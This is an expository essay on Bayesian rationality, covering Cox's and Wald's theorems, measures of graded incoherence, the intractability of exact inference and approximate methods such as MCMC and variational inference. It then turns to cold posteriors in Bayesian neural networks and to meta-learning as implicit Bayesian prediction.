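The physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability from rules of reasoning, without mentioning bets or scores. He represented the plausibility of a statement by a real number, and assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. He concluded that the numbers in any such system can be rescaled to obey the probability axioms, so the system is, as *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) puts it, probability theory in disguise. Someone who always states the square of a probability meets these requirements, but she would lose money if she bet using her unrescaled numbers, which price heads and tails on a fair coin at 0.25 each. Cox's proof needs more assumptions than he made explicit. *A Counterexample to Theorems of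 Cox and Fine* (2011) describes a system with finitely many possibilities that meets strong versions of his requirements but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern lists several sets of assumptions that would repair the theorem, but considers all of them rather strong and arguably unnatural.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is about decision rules, which specify an action for every possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald proved that under certain conditions every admissible rule is one a Bayesian with some prior would choose. According to *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021), these conditions are strong, and without them some admissible rules are not Bayesian. Wald also proved a weaker version, recounted in *On Extended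 Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), in which admissible rules are at least limits of Bayesian ones. The theorem gives good reason to think that sensible agents act as if they had a prior, but the prior may be absurd. A factory operator who stops every machine without looking at the test follows an admissible rule, because any rule that sometimes lets a machine run will make more mistakes with faulty ones. She acts like a Bayesian who is certain that every machine is faulty, although 99% of them are sound.

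### How far from coherence?

A person with opinions on a few hundred statements about the next election and the economy cannot check that they are all coherent with one another. If all we can conclude from probability theory is that she is irrational, like everyone else, the theory isn't very informative. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an ideal can matter even if nobody can reach it, as long as we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. He compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe turns a perfect cylinder, but some parts are closer to the specification than others, which gives the workshop a reason to buy a better lathe.

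Zynda's own way of ranking agents was to ask which portions of their credences are coherent. A person whose credences are all off by a hair does badly on this test, as Zynda acknowledged, since hardly any of them fit together exactly. More recent work measures numerical distance instead. The incoherence of a set of credences *c* is its distance *d* from the nearest coherent set *p*:

I(c) = min { d(c, p) : p is coherent }.

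This leaves the choice of *d*, and the two arguments for coherence suggest different choices. The first is the money a bookmaker can extract. He can make a sure loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes, so the measure has to limit them. If no ticket pays more than $1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. For the woman that is 0.2, because she could lower either credence by 0.2 or both by 0.1. An alternative is to divide the loss by the total stakes, but that measure can stay the same when she has more incoherent credences. If she also has credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about a second, unrelated bill, her sure loss with $1 tickets doubles to $0.40, as one would expect, but it is still 10% of the stakes.

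The accuracy argument suggests measuring incoherence by a distance that matches the scoring rule. For the Brier score this is squared distance, so the woman's incoherence is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proves that for a broad family of such measures there is exactly one nearest coherent set, which for her is (0.5, 0.5). By the betting measure, however, (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6) are equally near.

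### Moving closer

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel asked whether an agent gains anything by becoming less incoherent without becoming fully coherent. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), they proved that she does if she moves in the right direction. Let *p\** be the coherent set nearest to her credences *c*, and let her move some fraction λ of the way there:

c_λ = (1 − λ)c + λp\*, with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

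Her new credences are less incoherent than the old ones and more accurate in every possible case. The theorem covers continuous proper scoring rules that add up the penalties for separate statements and are also convex, as the Brier score is. The woman's options look like this:

| Credences in A and not-A | Sure loss with $1 tickets | Brier penalty, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.520 |
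| 0.55, 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | none | 0.500 |

Going halfway to coherence removes half of her sure loss and three quarters of her avoidable penalty. An agent who will never be perfectly coherent, like Zynda's machinist, therefore still benefits from getting closer, and the first steps improve her accuracy the most.

The direction of the change matters. If she keeps 0.6 for A and lowers not-A to 0.4, she becomes coherent and no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss, but her penalty if the bill fails rises from 0.52 to 0.72. Among coherent credences, only those that give A between about 0.49 and 0.51 earn a lower penalty than her present ones whether or not the bill passes. She may still have excellent reasons to choose 0.6 and 0.4, such as evidence that the bill will pass, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of improvement.

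The theorem also doesn't show that a less incoherent agent is always better than a more incoherent one. Suppose the bill passes. A man who had credence 0.9 that it would pass and 0.2 that it wouldn't was incoherent, and could have lost $0.10 to a bookmaker. His neighbour's credences were 0.1 and 0.9, which are coherent. The man's penalty is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and his neighbour's is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.85 and 0.15, would have reduced the man's penalty by only 0.005. His incoherence was a fault, but a much smaller one than his neighbour's confidence that the bill would fail.

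### Accuracy left on the table

De Bona and Staffel's theorem compares an agent with herself a little further along one path. It gives no reason to rank the woman at (0.6, 0.6) against the man at (0.9, 0.2), even though he is clearly closer to coherence. Giacomo Molinari, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, found a way to compare them in *An accuracy characterisation of approximate coherence* (2024). He asked how much accuracy an agent gives up for certain. For each alternative set of credences *g*, find the smallest improvement it would bring in any possible case *w*, then pick the alternative for which this is largest:

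A(c) = max over g of min over w of [ S(c, w) − S(g, w) ],

where S is the penalty. Molinari proved that A(c) is exactly equal to I(c) when the distance matches the scoring rule, and his proof does not need the rule to be convex. The woman's incoherence of 0.02 is therefore the largest improvement she could have been sure of, and the man's is 0.005.

So every comparison of incoherence is also a comparison of how much guaranteed accuracy people miss out on. To conclude that the man's credences are better than the woman's, we need a further principle, that it is in some sense better to miss out on less guaranteed accuracy. Molinari supports this principle with an analogy to ordinary choices. Someone who passes up a sure gain of 90 seems to choose worse than someone who passes up a sure gain of 1, even if the first person might end up with more. He does not consider this analogy conclusive.

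The principle is plausible as a judgement of how well people manage their credences, because the accuracy they forgo is exactly what they could have gained by thinking harder, without new evidence. But it is a poor way to choose an adviser, since the neighbour who gave the bill a 10% chance forgoes no guaranteed accuracy.

Incoherence is also a limited sign of poor calibration. Without knowing any outcomes, an observer can see that a forecaster's probabilities don't add up, and Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much miscalibration this proves. It may prove none, as with the newspaper that combined two weather forecasters. The figures it printed were each calibrated, even though they added up to 120% on most days. The fault appears only when we look at both figures together: on days when the paper gave a 90% chance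 of dry weather, it rained 10% of the time, not the 30% the paper had forecast.

In one of Kato's examples, the average distance from coherence is 3/16, but this proves a miscalibration of only 1/16 when we judge each forecast by its own value. Anyone who reported the distance as the degree of miscalibration, for example in an audit of a language model, would be claiming three times as much miscalibration as the distance proves.

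### Does learning change the ranking?

Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that rankings of incoherent agents can depend on chance. He argues that if one agent is less incoherent than another and both update properly on the same evidence, the first should not end up more incoherent than the second, because then our judgment of how rational they are would depend on how a coin landed.

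His example has two agents, here called Ann and Ben, and a coin whose chance of landing tails, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1. Each agent spreads credence over the values of θ along a curve, and the area under the curve is 1 if the agent is coherent. Ann's curve is 1/(1 − θ), and Ben's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). They toss the coin once. Each then updates by multiplying their curve by the probability of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

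| | Area under Ann's curve | Area under Ben's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

Before the toss, Ben is closer to coherence than Ann. He is still closer if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, Ann becomes perfectly coherent and Ben doesn't.

The weak point is the updating rule. Babic leaves out the rescaling step of conditionalization because it would erase the incoherence he wants to follow. But without that step, coherent agents become incoherent too. Someone who starts with a flat curve, with an area of 1, has an area of one half after a single toss. The agent who lost $0.08 to the bookmaker also skipped this step, since the 0.4 she planned to adopt was her unscaled credence in "A and B". So the example is better evidence about a faulty way of learning than about rankings of incoherence.

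Babic anticipates this reply. He thinks that if agents do rescale, all that matters is whether they can. Ben always can, but Ann can only after heads, because no rescaling turns an infinite area into 1. This is a fair point about statistical practice, where Bayesians often use priors with an infinite area for convenience and just need the posterior to have a finite one. But it doesn't help much with people whose credences fail to add up in ordinary ways.

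De Bona and Staffel propose a different rule for those people, that they should plan updates that add as little as possible to their sure loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to 0.9, so she can already lose $0.10 for certain. She now has to plan how confident to be in A if she learns B. The smallest repair to her credences raises the first two by 0.1 in total, which puts her credence in A given B between 0.44 and 0.56, depending on how she divides the increase. Planning to move to 0.5 adds nothing to her sure loss, but planning to move to 0.3 does. For a coherent agent the rule reduces to conditionalization. An incoherent agent who follows it ends up with coherent credences, so a lucky toss cannot leave her more coherent than somebody else who follows it too.

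### Does less exposure to bookmakers mean better decisions?

People need their credences to guide them to good decisions, and few will meet a bookmaker who knows all their credences. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, argues that the size of an agent's sure loss is a bad measure of how well credences guide decisions. In an example he borrows, Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. Any move toward the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, reduces both his sure loss and his Brier penalty, but he should clearly have credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails.

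Joyce had already answered this as an objection to the accuracy argument. Saying that Churchill, Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, Antarctica, in every season doesn't amount to recommending Churchill. Likewise, (0.5, 0.5) is sure to beat Joshua's credences, which proves that something is wrong with them but doesn't make (0.5, 0.5) the right replacement. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) would lower his penalty from 0.68 to 0.50, while using what he knows about the coin would lower his expected penalty to 0.32.

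The straight path can even make his decisions worse. Konek gives Joshua two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he now chooses G, which is correct. Once that credence rises above one third, he switches to F and loses 0.8 on average, although he has become less vulnerable to bookmakers. He would do better to keep his credence in heads fixed and raise his credence in tails. Halfway along that path, his credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails, while halfway along the original path they are both 0.35. His sure loss is the same at both points, but his expected Brier penalty is 0.41 at the first and 0.545 at the second.

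Konek's remedy is to measure the practical value of credences with proper scoring rules as well. This works because of a result by the statistician Mark Schervish. In a choice between two options that turns on whether A is true, the agent's credence *x* matters only because it falls above or below some threshold *t*. The factory operator's threshold was 20%. She gave up $800 if she ran a faulty machine and $200 if she stopped a sound one. In general the two mistakes cost amounts proportional to 1 − t and t. If *m(t)* is how often the agent meets each threshold, her average losses are

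∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt if A is true, and ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt if A is false.

These come to (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, half the Brier score, when all thresholds are equally common. They give the log score when extreme thresholds are much more common, with m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)).

A proper scoring rule is therefore the average loss from acting on a credence over some range of choices between two options, so Predd and colleagues' theorem about accuracy also applies to decisions. For any incoherent agent, there are coherent credences that would lead to better choices on average, whatever turns out to be true. This is a better practical argument than the one about bookmakers because it covers ordinary decisions.

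The benefits of partial improvement also depend on which scoring rules apply. An agent may care about accuracy by one proper rule and face decisions that correspond to another. Konek proves that some small step toward coherence is sure to improve both scores if the two rules are similar enough, in a precise sense. The Brier score is similar enough to both the log score and a third proper rule, the spherical score, but the log and spherical scores are too different from each other. For credences of 0.9 and 0.2, two rules pass the test if (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25 exceeds a number that depends on the rules. For the log and spherical scores that number is about 2.35, so they fail, and any step that is sure to improve one score might make the other worse.

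Konek admits that he cannot fully defend the assumption that an agent's two rules will be similar. His proof covers only a single statement and its negation, and his measure of practical value covers only choices between two options. An agent with many connected credences and many options may still gain from every step toward coherence, but nobody has yet proved that she can always find a step guaranteed to improve both her beliefs and her decisions.

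## Why exact inference is out of reach, and the methods that replace it

The agents in the last section had credences about a bill, a coin or a horse race, but an ideal agent has credences about everything it considers possible. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no variables, and the agent needs a probability for each. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it can work out the last one from the others, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 to specify. The factory example had two variables, fault and alarm, so three numbers were enough. Thirty variables take over a billion numbers, and 300 take more than there are atoms in the observable universe. To conditionalize, the agent must then revise the whole list.

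A Bayesian network stores the same information more compactly. It is a diagram in which arrows lead to each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it, together with a table of each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete combination is the product

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

If no variable has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so 30 variables need at most 240. That solves the storage problem, but answering a question about a single variable can still require adding up these products for an enormous number of combinations of values.

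### Hard in the worst case

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" true. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every long formula. In the network, a fair coin decides each letter, and other variables work out the formula from the coins. The probability that the formula comes out true is then the share of choices that satisfy it, which here is 4 out of 8. The puzzle has a solution exactly when this probability is above 0. A fast method of exact inference for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems that most computer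 scientists believe have no fast general solution.

When there is no evidence to take into account, one can approximate the answer by simulating the network many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. For networks with evidence, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless those puzzles have a fast solution after all, no fast method can guarantee an error below any fixed margin smaller than one half, which is the most that someone who always answers 0.5 can be off by. Kwisthout notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

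To see why, suppose the evidence is that the formula is true. The probability of A is then 1 if every solution has A true, and 0 if every solution has A false. An estimate that is off by less than one half is enough to tell these cases apart, and if A can be either, both values work. We can fix A accordingly, then do the same for B and each remaining letter. Once every letter has a value, those values are a solution to the formula. Randomized methods that succeed only with high probability face almost the same obstacle.

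These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on *every* network, but many particular networks are easy. One known reason is low treewidth, a property of networks whose connections are mostly local. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* gives the time for finding the most probable explanation as roughly cʷ × n, where c is the number of values each variable can take, w is the treewidth and n is the number of variables. For 300 yes-or-no variables, that is about 10,000 steps if w is 5, and more than 10³² if w is 100.

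The difficulty of inference also depends on the probabilities in the network. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomized method for networks with little evidence in which no variable depends too sharply on its parents. They measure this dependence by the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's parents can give to one of its values. In the factory, the alarm has a probability of 0.9 or 0.05, so the ratio is 18. A test that never gave a false alarm would have an infinite ratio, because the lowest probability would be zero. Networks that encode logic puzzles are full of such variables, which is why Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle to fast inference.

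Unlikely evidence also makes inference harder. The simplest way to use evidence is to simulate the network repeatedly and discard every run that disagrees with the evidence. An operator who has heard one alarm keeps about one run in 17. After 20 independent fifty-fifty observations, she would keep about one in a million.

### Five substitutes for the exact posterior

Apart from training a neural network to do the inference, there are five standard methods.

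**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) needs only a formula for the prior times the likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis. It starts at one hypothesis, proposes a random move to another, and compares this product for the two. If the new value is at least as high, it moves. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, so it moves with probability one third if the new value is a third as high. After many repetitions, the list of hypotheses visited contains each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The sum in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is too long to calculate, cancels out of each comparison. The method tends to fail when the posterior has several separate peaks, because the chain can stay on one of them for an impractically long time.

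**Particle filters** track something that changes over time, such as a robot's position. They start with a collection of guesses, called particles, drawn from the prior. After each observation, they move every particle as the model prescribes, weight it by the likelihood, and draw a new collection in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 particles for the factory machine, about 10 represent a faulty machine at first. After an alarm, about 154 in the new collection do, matching the exact posterior of 15%. With only 50 particles, there is a 61% chance that none represents a faulty machine at the start. In that case, no number of alarms can raise the estimate above zero unless the model lets machines break down later.

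**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with the best member of a simpler family of distributions, such as bell curves. To find it, the method relies on an identity that holds for any distribution q over the hypotheses θ:

log P(data) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior), where L(q) = E_q[ log P(data | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The left side doesn't depend on q, and KL divergence is never negative, so L(q) is a lower bound on log P(data). A computer can calculate L(q) without the posterior, and raising L(q) reduces the divergence by the same amount.

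This divergence puts q first, the reverse of the order Filbry and colleagues chose for testing language models. It heavily penalizes a q that assigns probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalizes one that misses regions where the posterior has substantial probability. If the posterior has two equal peaks far apart, a q that covers just one has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69. The method therefore tends to produce distributions that are too narrow.

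**The Laplace approximation** finds the most probable hypothesis and centers a bell curve on it, with a width set by how sharply the posterior curves at its peak. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a new test's false alarm rate, so she starts with a flat prior. She tries the test on 10 sound machines and gets one alarm. The posterior peaks at 10%, and the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. The curve therefore gives a 15% probability to a false alarm rate below zero. It also gives less than a 2% probability to a rate above 30%, when the correct figure is 11%, because the bell curve is symmetrical and the exact posterior is lopsided. With more data, most posteriors of this kind become more symmetrical and the approximation improves.

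**Ensembles** are the least obviously Bayesian method. A designer trains several neural networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty, but nothing guarantees that they disagree as much as the posterior requires. In some versions, training also pushes the networks' weights apart. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin point out in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) that networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions. A designer can therefore push the predictions apart instead.

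### One posterior, two methods

Two machine parts each weigh about 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 3 grams. An engineer puts both on a scale whose error has a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it shows 200 grams. She now knows the total much more precisely than the weight of either part. The posterior over the two weights is a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of −0.9, so if one part is heavier than she thinks, the other is probably lighter.

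The most common kind of variational inference, called mean-field, treats the unknowns as independent. The version of MCMC used here redraws one weight at a time from its distribution given the other, starting from a bad guess of 120 grams for part A. Both can be worked out exactly:

| | Part A (g) | Total (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 100.0 ± 2.18 | 200.0 ± 0.97 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 100.0 ± 0.95 | 200.0 ± 1.34 |
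| MCMC after 5 rounds | 107.0 ± 2.04 | 199.2 ± 0.97 |
| MCMC after 20 rounds | 100.3 ± 2.18 | 200.0 ± 0.97 |

The mean-field answer is much too confident about part A. Its 0.95 grams is the uncertainty that would remain if the engineer knew the weight of part B exactly. But it is not confident enough about the total, because it ignores how errors in the two weights cancel. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* lists two conditions for success: the family must contain a good approximation, and the method must find it. More computing doesn't help here because the family contains no good approximation. Independent weights with the correct spread of 2.18 grams would give the total an uncertainty of ± 3.08 grams.

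MCMC has the opposite weakness. After 5 rounds it still depends on its starting point, but the error in part A's average shrinks by 19% each round and eventually disappears.

The credences in all four rows are coherent, so each would score zero on the measures of incoherence from the last section. Those measures therefore can't be used to distinguish good approximations from bad ones. The error arises in updating from prior to posterior, and finding it requires comparing the approximation with the exact posterior or with the facts.

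### Does a closer posterior predict better?

Neural networks are the hardest test of this. Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible settings and averages their predictions. If the prior and likelihood are right, predictions from the exact posterior should be the best available.

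Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported the contrary in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Using careful MCMC sampling, they found that the Bayesian posterior predicted systematically worse than simpler methods, including ordinary training. They got much better results by raising the posterior to a power:

P_T(θ | data) ∝ [ P(data | θ) × P(θ) ]^(1/T).

The Bayesian posterior has a temperature T of 1, while a "cold" posterior has a lower T and concentrates on the hypotheses that were already most probable. After one alarm in the factory, the odds against a fault are 5.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become about 30 to 1, so the probability of a fault falls from 15% to 3% with no new evidence. Wenzel and colleagues found that temperatures far below 1 significantly improved a 20-layer network's predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten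 categories. They also noted that, as of early 2020, no company had publicly reported using Bayesian neural networks in its products.

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found instead that T = 1 gave nearly optimal predictions and that cooling sometimes made them worse. They used a much more accurate kind of MCMC, which processes the whole training set at every step instead of small batches. They attributed the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each picture. The copies carry extra information that the usual likelihood leaves out, so a sharper posterior may be closer to the right one.

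That was only part of the explanation. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci and colleagues (2021) showed that each of these three factors can produce the effect on its own. Curation matters because people who assemble datasets often discard pictures that labellers disagree about. If three labellers had to agree on every picture, each label carries about as much evidence as three ordinary ones, and the appropriate likelihood is roughly the cube of the usual one. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which the effect persisted after researchers handled augmentation in a properly Bayesian way. In 2023 *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* still described the effect as not completely explained.

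*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these causes. It proves that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should, and that a cold posterior is the exact posterior for a different prior and likelihood. On this view, cooling corrects a bad model and isn't evidence against Bayes' rule. This explanation resembles the defence Ngo complained about, in which defenders of the ideal can always blame the prior, but it has testable consequences. If augmentation causes the effect, removing augmentation should weaken it, and it did in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

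In the most recent work, Cheng and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the approximations. They trained networks on three sets of images without augmentation, using seven versions of the methods above with four families of priors, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The prior family made little difference. Cooling helped the mean-field methods a great deal, had mixed results for the Laplace approximation, and affected ensembles much less. Even at their best temperatures, the mean-field methods were the least accurate, while the ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training. The researchers did limited tuning of each method, and only for accuracy, so the exact ranking could change. They also warn that better-designed priors might matter more than the simple ones they tried.

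*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers et al., 2026) offers a reason why mean-field methods need cooling, which the two machine parts illustrate. Suppose the engineer only wants to predict what the scale will show if she weighs both parts together again, which depends on their total weight. Cooling the mean-field answer to T = 0.53 improves her predictions by reducing the uncertainty about the total from 1.34 grams to the correct value, 0.97. But it makes her beliefs about the individual parts less accurate. The uncertainty about part A falls from 0.95 to 0.69 grams, when it should be 2.18.

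So a closer approximation to the posterior doesn't always predict better. It helps if the model is good and the approximation improves in the respects that the prediction depends on. A neural network's weights matter only through the predictions they produce, so an approximate distribution over them can be very inaccurate without making the predictions worse, or nearly accurate without making them better. This is a problem for the idea that agents succeed to the extent that they approximate Bayesian inference, unless it specifies which posterior they should approximate and how to measure their distance from it.

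*Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on agents learning simplified Atari games and found that colder temperatures generally worked better. This is surprising because agents that have to explore need to know what they don't know, so one might expect cooling to harm them more than other agents. The cause may again be a poor model, but in these games deliberately overconfident agents generally outperformed agents that were closer to the Bayesian posterior for the same model.

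### Approximation as a defence of the ideal

Cognitive scientists who describe the mind as Bayesian have long known that exact inference is intractable, and they usually reply that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that approximation alone does not solve the problem. Many models of the mind have it search for the most probable explanation of what it observes. Finding that explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

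Kwisthout and colleagues argue that when a programmer's approximate algorithm runs fast, it is fast only on the problems she has tried, which must belong to an easy class. A good theory should specify that class, since it explains the algorithm's speed. They still think Bayesian models have great potential.

Kwisthout and van Rooij add that people use "approximation" for at least three things. An approximate explanation of why a car won't start may be almost as probable as the best explanation but blame completely different parts. It may blame mostly the same parts and yet be very improbable. Or it may come from a method that usually finds the best explanation. Anyone who appeals to approximation should say which they mean, identify features that would make it feasible, prove that those features are enough, and give evidence that real situations have them.

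Their own example is a method that picks random values for the unobserved variables, finds the best explanation for each set of values, and takes a majority vote. They show that it is fast if treewidth is low, variables have few possible values, and the unobserved variables rarely change which explanation is best. The evidence that human beliefs have low treewidth is rather indirect, namely that low treewidth helps computers avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and people presumably need to avoid that too.

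Even if the brain's approximations are feasible, the philosopher Arnon Levy argues, they don't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards. His main example in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) is a model in which people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running rough mental simulations and counting how often it collapses. People's judgements are consistent with their running only three to seven simulations. In a later experiment of this kind, people rated a combination of events (such as the tower collapsing *and* the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones) as more probable than one of the events alone, which violates the probability axioms. Supporters of the model explained the mistake by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy replies that even if this explanation is correct, people are still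 making an error. He is right, but this doesn't count against the Bayesian ideal as a standard for judging them.

Levy also denies that such people are even approximately Bayesian. He thinks "approximate" normally describes someone who is deliberately trying to get near a solution with less computation, or a method that comes very close to it. A brain that runs five simulations "simply works as it does", he writes, and meets neither condition, whereas a physicist who runs a million meets both.

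The first condition seems too strict, since a twelve-sided coin approximates a circle although it has no goal of doing so. The second can be examined numerically. Suppose an operator's brain draws five independent samples from the exact posterior after one alarm, where the probability of a fault is 15%, and she reports the share of faults among them. She will report zero 43% of the time, so her expected log penalty is infinite. But her expected Brier penalty is only a fifth higher than the ideal agent's, and in general n samples raise it by a fraction 1/n. Whether she is approximately Bayesian therefore depends on the score, and on how much accuracy her decisions require. Levy's argument shows that a scientist can't infer closeness to the ideal just because a model contains an approximation algorithm, but it doesn't show that people are far from the ideal.

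The opposite danger is that people can use sampling to excuse almost any mistake. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, uses it to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to an arbitrary number they have just heard. If the mind works like MCMC and stops early, it will show this bias, just as the chain for part A was still 7 grams too high after 5 rounds. This explanation is good, and it also predicts that anchoring should weaken when people have longer to think.

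Haydar's explanation of stubbornness is less convincing. In one set of experiments, people formed an opinion about whether risk-takers make good firefighters, then kept it despite contrary evidence. He suggests that the mind chooses which evidence to sample before Bayesian updating, and that it favours evidence that has been useful before. But the ideal agent conditionalizes on everything it learns, so a mind that leaves out unwelcome evidence departs from the ideal, however well it updates on the rest. Haydar acknowledges that researchers understand little about how this selection works.

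### Other standards for limited agents

The Bayesian standard may be the wrong one if nobody can meet it. Farquhar's thesis *Understanding approximation for Bayesian inference in neural networks* objects that the usual arguments for Bayesian inference divide reasoners into rational and irrational, and count every approximation as irrational. He wants a spectrum instead, but measures of incoherence can't provide one because they rate all coherent approximations the same.

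Resource rationality, a standard associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, measures how well reasoners use limited time, memory and computing power. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, gives a reason to want such a standard. A waiter brings three dishes to a table and learns who ordered the first two. Countless conclusions follow, but the only one useful to him is who gets the third. The probability axioms don't determine which conclusion he should draw first. Icard proposes treating each inference as an action, worth taking to the extent that it serves the agent's goals.

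Levy objects that this changes the subject. Whether more thinking is worthwhile is a practical question, while Bayesian norms concern what the evidence supports, which is what a scientist weighing a theory needs to know. But one can accept both standards. Resource rationality depends on the Bayesian one, because working out how much accuracy a shortcut loses requires some idea of the Bayesian answer. Resource rationality also sets a demanding test for anyone who builds approximate agents. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, observes that many scaled-down versions of the ideal agent depart so far from the theory that it may no longer justify them.

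Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute among philosophers about whether a standard of rationality should make allowances for an agent's limits. Jennifer Carr objects that making allowances for poor memory but not for prejudice is a matter of convention. David Thorstad replies that the distinction is based on an agent's fixed mental architecture, such as the capacity of its working memory. He accepts that, as a result, what is rational for one agent may not be rational for another.

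As a compromise, Lopez-Wild requires only what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. This rules out some credences that the standard axioms allow, such as giving every ticket in an infinite lottery a probability of zero while being certain that some ticket will win. Such credences add up correctly for any finite number of tickets but not for all of them together. He proves that, for a broad class of problems, no computer program can compute credences like these, and concludes that they can't be rational for any real agent.

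This result gives little guidance to an agent with 300 variables, because exact inference is computable in Lopez-Wild's sense even if it would take longer than the universe will last. Such an agent needs a standard that accounts for the number of steps inference takes, and that therefore depends on how many steps the agent can carry out.

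## Neural networks that learn to approximate Bayesian prediction

Another substitute for exact inference doesn't require anyone to write down a posterior. A programmer makes up many small prediction problems and trains a neural network to do well on them, without programming in Bayes' rule. If the training succeeds, the network's predictions come close to the ideal agent's. AI researchers call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn from the few observations in each new problem. Language models are trained in a related way, so the same argument may apply to them. The argument also bears on the dispute between Ngo and his commenters, which was ultimately about whether pretraining gives a network something that works like a prior.

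### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose each problem is a coin. The programmer draws its chance of heads at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and shows the network a series of flips. Before each flip, the network gives a probability of heads, and after the flip it receives the log penalty. The training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and moves on to a new coin.

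Consider all the training sequences that begin with one particular order of 7 heads and 3 tails. The network can't see which coin it is facing, so it has to give the same probability of heads in every one of them. Because the log score is proper, the best probability to give is the share of these sequences that continue with heads. The ten flips have a probability of

∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 1/1,320,

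and the same ten flips followed by heads have a probability of 1/1,980. So out of 1,980,000 training sequences, about 1,500 begin this way, and about 1,000 of those continue with heads. The best prediction is 2/3, or 8/12, which is exactly what an ideal agent with a flat prior would say. (In general its prediction is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two, a formula due to Laplace.)

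Coins that rarely land heads seldom produce seven heads in ten flips, so few of them are left among the 1,500. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

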